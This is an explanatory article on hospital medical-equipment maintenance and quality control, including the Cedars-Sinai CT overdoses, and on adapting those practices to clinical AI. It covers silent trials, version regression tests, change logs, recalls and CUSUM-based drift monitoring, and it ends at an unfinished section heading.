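The studies covered tens of thousands of devices of hundreds of types. Failures caused by servicing typically made up well under 1% of the codes technicians assigned. Wang's team also investigated all 518 patient incidents and close calls over ten years in which someone suspected an equipment failure. The team attributed six of them, about 1%, to a mistake by the person servicing the device. In 24x7 Magazine, Wang wrote that failures related to maintenance are now much rarer than the industrial quality target "Six Sigma" allows, which is usually defined as 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

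These figures are good evidence that technicians rarely injure patients by servicing equipment badly, but weaker evidence that inspections catch most hidden faults. The 518 cases include only those in which somebody suspected the equipment, and a pump that runs slightly fast may harm a patient without anyone noticing. Wang says that very few servicers are willing to report their own mistakes. He has also worked for companies that maintain hospital equipment, which gives him an interest in the result. The FDA's 2018 review of medical device servicing found that many providers did good work, but that the available evidence was not enough to determine whether there was a widespread problem.

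Wang is more critical of scheduled maintenance. According to a summary of one of his talks, preventive maintenance no longer prevents failures, although some inspections still find hidden and potential ones. He therefore wants hospitals to use their failure records to decide which scheduled work to keep. Modern electronics have few parts worth replacing before they fail, so testing is probably the most valuable part of the yearly visit for many devices.

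A single hospital will often have too little data to make that decision. Wang suggests that 100 similar devices can produce enough records for an analysis within a year, while a dozen would take several years. Even 100 devices are too few for rare hidden faults. At a rate of 2% a year, the hospital should expect two faults among them. If the rate doubled to 4%, the hospital would still have about a one in four chance of finding two or fewer, so it could easily miss the change.

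A longer interval also makes inspection results harder to interpret. If a hospital inspects its pumps every two years instead of every year, each round of inspections should find about twice as many hidden faults, because faults have had twice as long to build up. A manager who compares the share of failed inspections before and after the change might wrongly conclude that the pumps have become less reliable. Comparing the number of new faults per device per year avoids this mistake.

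Hospitals could solve the problem of small numbers by pooling their records, but they have used different codes and software. AAMI's *CMMS Collaborative White Paper* describes how six competing suppliers of maintenance software agreed on a standard set of failure codes. In *Evidence-based approach to medical equipment maintenance monitoring*, Gonnelli, Satta and colleagues (2017) applied a set of codes to repairs and scheduled services at a large hospital in Florence.

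A hospital can use standard codes and still record the wrong cause of a recurring fault. One reader who replied to Wang's article gave an example, though it is only one person's account. An infusion pump often broke when nurses pulled the tubing out roughly. The manufacturer did not sell the broken part separately, so hospitals sent the pumps away, and the service report mentioned only that the manufacturer had replaced a larger assembly. The hospital would then record a failed component, although the real cause was the way staff handled the pump.

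Reports from users help hospitals find obvious failures with little effort. Clinicians in effect test a thermometer every time they use it, and some hospitals just replace thermometers that fail instead of inspecting them all. But users don't report every failure. In Wang's example of the patient monitor, the staff knew its oxygen reading had failed and used a separate device so they could keep the monitor. Technicians also can't always reproduce a fault that a nurse has reported. Wang warns them not to assume the nurse made a mistake, because some faults come and go.

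### Control samples and test objects

Yearly inspections are too infrequent for equipment that can produce hundreds of wrong results a day. A blood analyser that reads potassium 10% too high still prints a believable number, and a doctor may treat the patient based on it. Laboratories therefore test their analysers, usually at least once a day, with control samples that contain a known amount of the substance being measured. Staff can then compare the analyser's result with the known amount.

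Results for the same control sample vary slightly even when the analyser works well, so staff first measure it many times to find the mean and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of the normal scatter. About one normal result in 22 falls more than 2 SD from the mean. A laboratory that stopped work at every such result would have many false alarms, but one that waited for a much larger error could miss a gradual shift.

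The clinical chemist James Westgard dealt with this problem by combining several rules. A single control result beyond 2 SD is only a warning to look more closely. Staff hold back patients' results if the controls show one of the patterns below. The last column gives the chance that a set of control results would show each pattern if the analyser were working normally.

| Rule | Pattern | Chance of a false alarm |
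|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | One result more than 3 SD from the mean | About 1 in 370 |
| 2-2s | Two results in a row more than 2 SD from the mean on the same side | About 1 in 970 |
| R-4s | Of two results in one run, one more than 2 SD above the mean and one more than 2 SD below | About 1 in 970 |
| 4-1s | Four results in a row more than 1 SD from the mean on the same side | About 1 in 790 |
| 10x | Ten results in a row on the same side of the mean | About 1 in 510 |

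Suppose a control has a mean of 100 and an SD of 2, and four days in a row the analyser reads 103, 102.5, 103 and 103.5. Each result is within 2 SD of the mean, so none is unusual on its own. But all four are more than 1 SD above the mean, which breaks the 4-1s rule, so the analyser has probably shifted. The 1-3s and R-4s rules are better at detecting when results have become more scattered.

If a fault is large enough to show in the next control, daily testing reduces its average duration from six months to half a day. However, the control does not test everything that happens to a patient's blood. If a nurse puts the wrong name on a tube, the analyser can measure the blood correctly and the patient will still get the wrong result.

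Imaging departments use test objects called phantoms, which contain materials and shapes of known size and density. At least once a year, a medical physicist scans a phantom on each CT scanner. The Joint Commission requires the physicist to check, among other things, that the image is uniform, faint objects are visible and the scanner measures distances and densities correctly. A radiologist might not notice a small loss of contrast in patients' scans because every patient looks different. The phantom stays the same, so a change in its image must come from the scanner or from how staff have set it up.

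The physicist also measures the radiation dose for standard adult and child scans of the brain and abdomen. Each measured dose must be within 20% of the dose the scanner displays.

The commission's rules now give less prominence to more frequent checks. Missing quality checks on scanners accounted for two of the ten most common equipment problems in 2025, and Bernstein marks the requirements for both checks as removed in 2026. Hospitals can continue the checks if they find them useful, and may still have to under Medicare rules, which require them to maintain imaging equipment as the manufacturer recommends.

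### The CT overdoses at Cedars-Sinai

In February 2008, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles began using a new protocol, or set of scanner instructions, for CT brain perfusion scans. These scans show blood flow in the brain and help doctors diagnose strokes. Staff made a mistake when they reset the scanner for the new protocol, according to Scientific American's *Hospital error leads to CT scan radiation overdoses in 206 patients*. The hospital blamed a misunderstanding about one of the scanner's default settings, according to Phend (2009), *When patients receive too much radiation from CT scans by mistake*.

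Over the next 18 months, 206 patients received 3 to 4 gray of radiation to the head, six to eight times the expected maximum of 0.5 gray. The scanner kept producing images, and a higher dose generally makes a CT image clearer, so the radiologists had no obvious reason to complain.

The problem came to light in August 2009, when a patient who had had the scan contacted the hospital about patchy hair loss, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA CT overdose probe focuses on Cedars-Sinai* (2009). Health Imaging's *Cedars-Sinai explains CT perfusion radiation overexposure* notes that hair loss or reddened skin would have appeared within six weeks of a scan. Some earlier patients may therefore have had symptoms in the spring of 2008, but if so, nobody connected them with the scanner in time.

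GE Healthcare, which made the scanner, said that its equipment had no malfunction or defect. If so, ordinary maintenance would have found nothing to repair, because the fault was in the instructions given to the scanner. The CMS guidance calls for a test after a major repair or upgrade, but a hospital could easily regard a new protocol as neither. Clinical staff can also change a protocol without involving the engineers.

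The hospital scanned about 11 of these patients a month. A yearly test that measured the dose for this protocol would, on average, have found such an error after six months and about 70 patients, and a monthly test after about six patients. If someone had scanned a phantom with the new protocol before its first use and compared the dose with the intended one, the hospital could have avoided all the overdoses.

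Cedars-Sinai contacted all 206 patients and added double-checks to its scanning. In October 2009, the FDA warned other hospitals that the case might reflect wider problems with CT quality assurance, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA investigates CT scan radiation overexposure risk*. By December, the agency and local health authorities had found at least 50 more patients with overdoses (Occupational Health & Safety, *FDA Interim Recommendations Address Excess CT Radiation Concerns*, 2009). These cases involved scanners from more than one manufacturer, so a flaw in one company's product could not explain them all. The FDA issued interim recommendations to imaging departments. LAist later put the possible total at more than 300 patients and named four hospitals.

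The yearly dose check that the Joint Commission now requires could still miss an error like this. Brain perfusion is not one of the four standard scans. The physicist also compares the measured dose with the dose the scanner displays, so a scanner that delivers eight times the intended dose would pass if it displays that dose accurately.

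## Which equipment practices can be applied to AI?

In principle, a hospital could manage an AI tool the way it manages an infusion pump, by listing it in an inventory, testing it before use, retesting it after changes and withdrawing it if it becomes unsafe. Researchers and hospitals have tried most of these steps on AI, though usually one at a time. Some of the steps miss faults in software that they would catch in a pump.

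### An inventory with versions and settings

An AI tool's inventory entry needs a software version, because an update can change how the tool behaves without changing its name. The American College of Radiology's non-binding *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends that radiology practices record each model's version, deployment date, intended purpose, acceptance test results, and the rules for selecting the images it receives. The list does not include the alert threshold, but a hospital would be wise to add it, since the right threshold for Epic's sepsis model varied widely between health systems.

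The hospital also needs a record of the equipment that supplies the AI with data. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 breast X-ray machines in the UK. It found seven models, each with between two and seven software versions in use, and some clinics had image settings that no other clinic used. Two clinics with the same AI and the same model of X-ray machine could therefore give the AI quite different images. Collecting this information took little extra work because medical physicists already scan a breast phantom as a routine check, and each stored image includes the machine's software version and settings.

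An inventory shows which tools need a test or are subject to a recall, but it does not detect faults, and it covers only the tools somebody has entered. AI tools can be easier to miss than a new pump, which a technician has to unpack. A predictive model may be a feature of the record system that an analyst switches on, and a department may subscribe to an AI scribe without telling the engineers. The American College of Radiology's recommendations also exclude AI that runs only inside a scanner, such as software that reconstructs CT images, so a hospital that relied only on those recommendations could overlook it.

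### Silent trials as acceptance tests

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the tool on its own patients but hides the output from the clinicians treating them. A mistake cannot affect anyone's care, and staff can later compare the output with what happened to each patient.

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran such a trial between August and December 2020. Its researchers had built a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which babies with a swollen kidney will need surgery. On stored images, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the AUROC for the trial's 523 kidneys was 0.50, no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney, including all 387 that did not need surgery.

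The team first suspected differences between the patients. The babies in the trial were younger than those in the original data, and more of the affected kidneys were on the right side. But adding age and kidney side to the model helped only slightly. Then the researchers noticed that the original images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

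That figure comes from the same images the team used to find the fault, so it could be too high. The researchers therefore retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where it reached 0.91. Better testing on the stored images would not have revealed the problem, because they were all in the right format.

A hospital that buys its AI could detect such a fault in the same way, but it would probably have to ask the manufacturer to repair it. It would also need enough patients with the condition. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospital stays in the Michigan study, so a hospital that wanted 100 true cases to estimate sensitivity, for example, would need about 1,400 stays. If the model caught 33 of the 100, its true sensitivity would probably be between 24% and 43%, which is precise enough to reject a model that should catch most cases. In the Scottish breast-screening data, screening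 found cancer in only about 8 women in 1,000, so a hospital would need to screen about 12,400 women to find 100 cancers. That would take the Scottish service about eight months.

Other hospitals have used silent trials. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a length-of-stay prediction model on 1,052 admissions over six months, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS team used a silent period to choose the settings for a chest X-ray tool and prepare the safety documents for its introduction. These trials have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, so hospitals that say they have done one may have done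 quite different amounts of testing.

Clinicians don't see the AI's output during a silent trial, so the trial cannot show how they will respond to it. They might, for example, ignore correct alerts or trust wrong ones. The trial also covers only the patients, equipment and software present while it runs.

### Re-running the same cases after an update

A hospital can keep a set of past cases with known answers and test each new version of an AI tool on them, much as imaging staff test a scanner with a phantom.

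In 2025, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston retested its software for outlining organs on CT scans after an upgrade. Staff planning radiotherapy use the outlines to limit the dose to healthy tissue. The team reran 75 cases it had used to test the previous version. *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* (Barati, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two versions performed about equally well for most organs. But in one of the 18 chest cases, the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. The team also rejected the software's breast outlines, as it had with the previous version. In one case, the software had marked a shoulder as the breast.

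A set of 18 cases can reveal a common fault but will probably miss a rare one. If a new version fails in one patient in 50, the set has only about a 30% chance of including such a patient. If the spinal fault is rare, the MD Anderson team was somewhat lucky to find it.

An update can also make a tool better on average but worse for some patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a mammography AI on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers found by screening, compared with 642 for the older one. With the update, 58 cancers gained the highest score and 11 lost it. A hospital should therefore compare versions case by case as well as on average, and have a doctor review the cases that the new version handled worse.

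The threshold may need to change as well. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of an AI that looks for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Both versions analyzed X-rays from the same 2,708 people in Vietnam, 280 of whom had tested positive for the disease.

| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People flagged for a tuberculosis test |
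|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

The new version generally gave higher scores, so a clinic that kept the old threshold would have sent 570 more people for testing and found 17 more cases, or about one for every 34 extra tests. With a higher threshold, the new version performed almost the same as the old one. Codlin and colleagues complain that developers have given little guidance on how to adjust to new versions.

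### Why a fixed set misses changes in the inputs

The Scottish breast-screening case shows the limit of this method, because there the X-ray machines' software changed and the AI did not.

A hospital can check whether an update has changed its AI by running stored images through it again and comparing the new scores with the old ones. This test can't detect the effect of an update to the X-ray machine, which changes only the images taken afterwards. The AI and the stored images remain the same, so the scores do too. If the Scottish service had re-run 1,000 images from before its X-ray machine was updated, the AI would have passed with a recall rate of around 10%, while recalling about three times that share of the women then coming for screening. The test would miss a change in the patients for the same reason.

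Staff scan a phantom afresh for each test, so the test includes the scanner, which a stored image bypasses. Feeding phantom images to the AI would not solve the problem, because the AI has learned to recognise cancer in breasts. Mackenzie and colleagues also warn that image processing may treat a phantom differently from breast tissue. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* reports that all the X-ray machines in the Scottish study met NHS quality standards, so the usual equipment tests did not help either.

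Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, recommend collecting a new set of cases when the patients, equipment or clinical workflow change. Collecting enough cases can take a long time. After the update, the Scottish researchers had so few cancers among the new images that they had to give the manufacturer 35 additional cases to set a reliable threshold. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, finding 35 cancers would take more than 4,000 screening visits. The hospital would have to monitor the AI's live output while it collected the cases.

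### A log of changes

A hospital can retest an AI after a change only if the people responsible for it know about the change. The log therefore needs to include updates to the AI, software upgrades on scanners, new laboratory codes and changes to the data feeds between computer systems. Different departments control these changes, so all of them need to contribute to the log.

The researchers in Scotland had to find the machine updates in the image files. With a log, they could have looked up the dates immediately. They could also have tested the AI after the first machine's update, before the other three machines got theirs. Such staggered upgrades are common. Mackenzie and colleagues looked at 14 years of records from one physics department and found between two and six software versions in use at the same time on one manufacturer's machines.

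Staff cannot predict from the log how a change will affect an AI tool. *The impact of updated imaging software* tested several models that diagnose breast cancer from ultrasound measurements. After an update to the imaging software, two of the models performed better and one performed worse. A hospital with three AI tools connected to the same scanner may therefore need to test all three after each update.

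Generative tools have more parts that can change. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* says laboratories should consider retesting when somebody changes the model, the prompts, the reference material or the tool's permissions. A hospital employee can edit a prompt in a few minutes, and the manufacturer's version number may stay the same. Changes would be even harder to log in software that learns while in use. Rick Schrenker, a retired clinical engineer, asks whether two pumps of the same make and model could come to behave differently if they learned from the treatments they delivered, and whether a technician could tell.

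A log also misses changes that nobody decides to make, such as an aging local population or a new virus, because no department submits a form for them.

### Recalls when the device is software

When a pump model is recalled, a technician has to find every unit in the building. A recalled AI may run on one server, so the hospital or the manufacturer can replace it for everyone at once. Working out which patients the faulty version has already affected is much harder.

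Suppose a manufacturer announces in June that the version it released in March misses small bleeds on brain scans. The hospital needs to know when it started using that version, which scans the AI read and what it reported, so that radiologists can recheck the right ones. If the system shows only the version now running, the hospital may not be able to identify those scans. It is safest to store the version and threshold with every output.

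Returning to the previous version can lead to more missed cases if the threshold isn't changed too. In the tuberculosis study, 10% of people with the disease scored below 0.50 with the new version, compared with 26% with the old one. A clinic that went back to the old version but kept its threshold at 0.50 would miss more than twice as many cases.

The American College of Radiology says manufacturers should supply release notes and notify customers before deploying a new version. This gives the hospital a chance to run its test cases first. The College's document does not describe what to do in a recall. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change and retire their models in routine practice.

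### Authority to suspend a tool

A technician who finds a faulty pump can label it and take it away. With an AI tool, it may be unclear who is allowed to switch it off. Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, an American non-profit that works on the safety of medical technology, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should settle who has this authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes three decisions: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit and putting it back into service.

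Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in 2020 when nurses complained, which shows that a hospital can stop a tool quickly. A silent failure produces no complaints, so the hospital needs to write down in advance what result would make it suspend a tool. For example, a breast-screening service could decide to suspend its AI if the recall rate on any machine doubles for two weeks. Without such a rule, staff may spend those weeks discussing whether the figures are serious enough.

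The rule also has to cover how the work will continue while the AI is off. If the AI has replaced one of two people reading each mammogram, switching it off means finding another reader. Before switching the tool back on, the hospital needs a test that suits the problem. Re-running stored cases is enough after a fault in the AI's software. After a change in the inputs, the tool should first run silently on new patients, because the Scottish AI would have passed a test on stored cases while the fault was still there.

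The American College of Radiology makes a hospital's AI governance group responsible for retiring ("sunsetting") models, but does not say who may stop one in an emergency. A committee that meets once a month would be too slow to respond.

### Where the comparison with a pump breaks down

A pump set to 100 millilitres an hour should deliver very nearly that rate in any hospital. A technician can measure this in a workshop without knowing anything about the patients. AI has no equivalent specification, because its accuracy depends on the patients, including how common the disease is among them.

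Part of the comparison with hospital equipment holds. Mahmood and colleagues want manufacturers to supply a set of reference cases, the results the AI should achieve on them, and how far those results may vary. A hospital could then check whether it had installed the software correctly, much as a technician checks a pump. It would still have to test the AI on its own patients to find out whether the AI was useful there.

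Pumps usually fail one at a time, so a nurse with doubts about one can fetch another. Every copy of an AI version has the same software faults, so a second copy will give the same wrong answer. One bad update can affect patients in every hospital that installs it.

A technician who tests one pump learns little about the next, but when one hospital finds a fault in a new AI version, the finding applies to every hospital with that version. Hospitals could therefore share the work of testing updates. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* calls for a national system with representative data to help set thresholds and quality standards. Each hospital would still have to test the AI on its own patients and equipment.

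### Who should do the work?

Several professions could claim the job of monitoring clinical AI, and their organisations tend to recommend their own members. AAMI (2023) published guidance for equipment managers, with a checklist for dealing with AI suppliers. Salim Kai, who teaches clinical engineering at Miami University, told the trade magazine TechNation that equipment managers have a critical role in "validating algorithms". However, his examples include AI that predicts when a ventilator or CT scanner will break down. An engineer can check such a prediction by seeing whether the machine fails, but needs a doctor's help to judge whether a cancer diagnosis is correct.

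Medical physicists have a strong claim to monitoring AI in imaging. In a commentary introducing the work of a group at the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), Mahmood and colleagues call quality assurance in imaging "the core responsibility of medical physicists". AAPM (2025) has also published guidance on independently checking "black box" radiotherapy systems, and radiation physicists led the tests at MD Anderson. But medical physicists usually work in imaging and radiation, so a sepsis model would normally fall outside their work.

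Hospital IT and informatics staff are the obvious people to look after predictive models because they run the record system and its data feeds, but they may not have the time. *Concerns raised over how hospitals can validate radiology AI algorithms* (Fornell) quotes Allen, a radiologist, as saying that IT teams are "maxed out". He says this is why the American College of Radiology built AI-Lab, software that makes it easier for departments to test an algorithm themselves.

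Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that doctors should be central to monitoring because they are "uniquely positioned" to detect subtle problems. The Scottish case is evidence against relying on doctors for this, because the update barely affected how the radiology staff read the images. Doctors are still needed to decide which errors matter and to supply the correct answers in a test set.

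Clinical engineers are often said to lack the data skills for this task, but the same objection applies to most of the alternatives. AAMI says that everyone who develops, manages or uses AI in healthcare needs more knowledge. People interviewed for Health Education England's *4.3 Local validation* thought clinicians might not welcome the job without specialist training, and doubted that every hospital could sustain the work. They suggested local clinical scientists or a central organisation instead.

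The objection is also stronger for some tasks than for others. A technician who already keeps an inventory, records repairs and follows up recalls could do the same for AI. The technician could also run a prepared set of cases and compare the results with written limits. Choosing the cases, setting the limits and explaining a failure require a data scientist and a clinician. In Toronto, tracing the failure to an image format took a team from several disciplines. A small hospital could do the routine work itself and share the specialists with other hospitals.

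The American College of Radiology's list of people who may be involved in an AI programme includes doctors, physicists, IT staff, data scientists, administrators and lawyers, but not clinical engineers. A hospital that staffed its programme from that list would leave out clinical engineering, the department with the most practice in inventories, repairs and recalls.

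## How can a hospital detect drift when correct answers come late or never?

A technician can check an infusion pump against a measuring instrument at any time. To check a diagnostic AI tool, staff have to know which patients had the disease. A radiologist usually confirms or rules out a brain bleed the same day, but a cancer that the AI missed on a mammogram may take years to appear. A note from an AI scribe has no single correct version to check it against. The right monitoring method therefore depends on which correct answers the hospital gets and how soon.

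### Control charts and the CUSUM test

A hospital that learns the correct answers promptly can track the AI's accuracy on a control chart. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* distinguishes common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter from month to month, from special-cause variation, which has a particular cause that staff can look for. Both can lower a tool's accuracy in a given month, and the chart's limits help staff tell them apart.

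If a hospital sees 20 patients with a brain bleed each month and its AI normally detects 90% of bleeds, the AI will catch about 18 in a typical month, but sometimes only 15 or 16 by chance. A control chart with limits at 3 standard deviations from the mean, a common choice, gives an alarm only if the AI catches 13 or fewer. If the AI's sensitivity falls to 80%, the chance of a month that bad is about 9%, so the hospital would wait almost a year, on average, for the alarm.

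The chart is slow because it judges each month separately. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, carries the evidence over from one case to the next. Page first described it in 1954, according to *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, and hospitals already use it to follow surgeons' results. For yes-or-no outcomes, the method compares two explanations, here that sensitivity is still 90% or that it has fallen to 80%. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the formula for the points that each case adds to a running score:

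- A missed bleed adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693, because misses are twice as likely if sensitivity has fallen.
- A caught bleed adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118, because catches are slightly less likely.

The score starts at zero and never goes below it. One missed bleed raises the score about as much as six caught bleeds lower it. While the AI misses one case in ten, the score drifts downwards and mostly stays near zero. If it misses two in ten, the average change per case is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044, so the score climbs. With an alarm threshold of 3, the climb takes roughly 3/0.044 = 68 patients with a bleed, or a little over three months at 20 a month. The real average is shorter, about 53 patients, because the floor at zero cancels some of the downward steps. If sensitivity fell to 50%, the score would pass 3 much sooner, after about ten patients.

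A lower threshold finds the drop earlier but gives more false alarms, as the table shows for the same hospital.

| Threshold | Patients with a bleed until the alarm | Time until the alarm | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | Just over 2 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 68 | Just over 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 4 | 90 | 4.5 months | 7 years |

The monthly chart gives even fewer false alarms, about one in 35 years. But a CUSUM with a threshold high enough to match that rate would still detect the drop in about half the time the chart takes.

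*KAISEN* (2026), which presents software for auditing risk models across groups of patients, measured the same trade-off in an experiment. The researchers inserted an artificial shift halfway through each of 48 runs, covering 16 diseases. At the lowest and most sensitive threshold, the CUSUM detected 41 shifts after an average of 1.5 batches of data, but it gave a false alarm about once in every ten normal batches. Doubling the threshold reduced false alarms to one in 52 normal batches, but the CUSUM then detected 38 shifts and took an average of 2.9 batches.

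A tool that predicts a risk instead of a yes or no needs a separate chart for calibration. If 500 patients each have a predicted risk of 10%, about 50 should have the event. If 75 do, the model is underestimating the risk, and chance would very rarely produce so large a gap. The AUROC may not change, because the model can still rank the patients correctly. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, applied a form of CUSUM to the calibration of a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The test gave an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the model unchanged, but the model stayed well calibrated when they kept retraining it.

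None of these methods can count a missed bleed that nobody ever finds out about.

### Small hospitals and small groups of patients

A CUSUM accumulates evidence with each case, so a hospital with few cases waits longer. At 5 bleeds a month instead of 20, it takes almost 14 months to see the 68 patients. A large hospital has the same problem with a small group of its patients. If a tenth of its 20 monthly cases are in people under 40, a separate chart for that group would take nearly three years to detect the same drop.

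By the time of the alarm, the AI has missed about seven more bleeds than it should have, whether those 68 patients came in three months or fourteen, so slower detection at the small hospital doesn't harm more patients there. But if ten small hospitals use the same faulty version and each keeps its own chart, they will miss about 70 extra bleeds in total. If they add their cases to one chart, they will reach the threshold in about six weeks, after about seven extra misses in total. Pooling helps most with faults in the AI's software, which all the hospitals share. If only one hospital's scanner were faulty, the good results from the other nine would dilute the effect on the shared chart.

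Hospitals may be unable or unwilling to send patient records to each other. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists a research project on federated evaluation, in which each site tests the AI on its own patients and shares only the results.

Extra charts also mean extra false alarms. A hospital with five tools and six patient groups for each would have 30 charts. If each gives a false alarm every two and a half years, staff will have to investigate one every month.

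*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports better results than this arithmetic suggests, with few false alarms and short delays when a CUSUM tracked sensitivity. But the researchers created 200 batches of 1,000 by resampling stored mammograms, whereas a clinic has to wait for new patients with cancer.

### Counting what the tool flags

A hospital can track how many patients a tool flags without knowing the correct answers, as the researchers did with the recall rate in the Scottish breast-screening study. CUSUM works here too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes a version in which staff take each new measurement, subtract the normal value and a small allowance (often half an SD), and add the result to a running total. The usual alarm limit for the total is 4 SD. If a large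 screening service normally recalls 10% of women each week, with an SD of 1 percentage point, and the rate moves to 12%, the total grows by 1.5 points a week and passes the limit in the third week. A second total, for decreases, would take little extra work and would catch a tool that has begun to flag too few patients.

The count is much less useful when a disease is rare. Of 1,000 women screened, about eight have cancer. If an AI recalls 100 of the 1,000 and its sensitivity then falls from 90% to 80%, it will recall about 99, a drop too small to see on a chart of the recall rate.

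### Comparing new patients with old ones

A hospital can also check whether the data going into the AI have changed. For a single input, such as age or a blood test, Rotalinti and colleagues list standard statistical tests that compare two distributions. Images are harder to compare because each contains millions of pixels. A common solution is to use a neural network to reduce each image to a few hundred numbers, then measure how far this month's set is from an older one. To test whether that distance could be due to chance, the computer shuffles the images between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart.

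In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario. An AI examined the X-rays for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The researchers looked for drift in the images, the AI's outputs, or both. They also tracked the AI's accuracy, using software to extract the correct answers from radiologists' reports.

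When COVID-19 arrived, the combined test gave a delayed alarm. The patients had clearly changed, but the AI's accuracy, measured by average AUROC, hardly moved. This is only partly reassuring, because the average covered 14 findings and COVID-19 was not one of them. In further experiments with artificial changes in the patients, the results for single findings moved more than the averages did.

The test was also more sensitive to some changes in the patient mix than to others. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took an extra 30%, and Kore and colleagues could not explain why. Detection also depended on sample size. When they added men to samples of 500 images, the test raised no alarm at any level they tried. With 4,000 images, it raised one after they added 40%. A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000.

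Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested a similar method on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks, and they used its outputs to compare groups of patients. The table shows their results alongside those from the chest X-rays.

| Change | Alarm? | Measured accuracy |
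|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, chest X-rays (Kore and colleagues) | Yes, with a delay | Average AUROC stable |
| COVID-19, hospital records (Subasri and colleagues) | Only around April 2020 | An updated model did better than an unchanged one |
| Number of BNP tests, for heart failure, at one hospital | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.26 in patients with nervous system diseases |
| Number of D-dimer tests, for blood clots, at the same hospital | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.16 in patients with digestive diseases |
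| More sensitive troponin test, for heart damage, at two hospitals | No | No loss reported |
| Model from community hospitals used in academic ones | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.05 in patients aged 65 or older; mixed results in younger ones |

The Toronto alarms matched real losses better than the Ontario one did, but many of the losses were in particular groups of patients. Some of these groups were small, so the exact size of those losses is uncertain. This method can find changes that nobody would think to report to the people in charge of an AI, such as the change in how often doctors ordered the two blood tests.

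Subasri and colleagues then used the alarms to decide when to retrain the model. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and during the pandemic it worked better than leaving the model alone. The direction of the pandemic result is more believable than its size. The paper reports an AUROC improvement of 0.44, which is implausibly large. Even if the retrained model had been perfect, the unchanged one would have scored only 0.56, close to guessing, yet the paper reports 0.75 to 0.87 for the original model in different patient groups.

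The *CheXstray* system (2022) combined patient details, image data and the AI's outputs into one drift score. In simulations, the score rose and fell with measures based on correct answers. But comparing inputs cannot detect pure concept drift, because the inputs look the same as before.

An input alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to measure accuracy, and Kore and colleagues recommend using it to decide when to pay for that work. It can also show that the sample a hospital reviews no longer matches its patients. For example, a tool with an error rate of 10% in men and 20% in women would have an overall error rate of 11% at a hospital where 90% of patients are men. If 90% of patients were later women, the overall rate would rise to 19%, but a reviewer who still sampled 90 men and ten women every month would keep measuring 11%.

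### Using the model's own confidence

Many AI models produce a confidence score with each answer. If the scores are accurate and average 92% over 1,000 scans, about 920 of the answers should be right. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the developers first have to adjust the scores using scans with known answers.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) makes this correction separately for each diagnosis. A single correction can make the total look right while overstating accuracy for common conditions and understating it for rare ones. Separate corrections also make it possible to estimate sensitivity, which matters more to patients than overall accuracy. Across 6,572 test settings, some outside medicine, the method cut estimation error in real-world classification tasks by 43% compared with earlier methods.

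The method needs the model's raw outputs, which manufacturers of commercial devices rarely provide. It was also designed mainly for changes in how images are made. If a model gives wrong answers with high confidence on a disease that was not in its training data, its average confidence will still look normal.

### Asking other models

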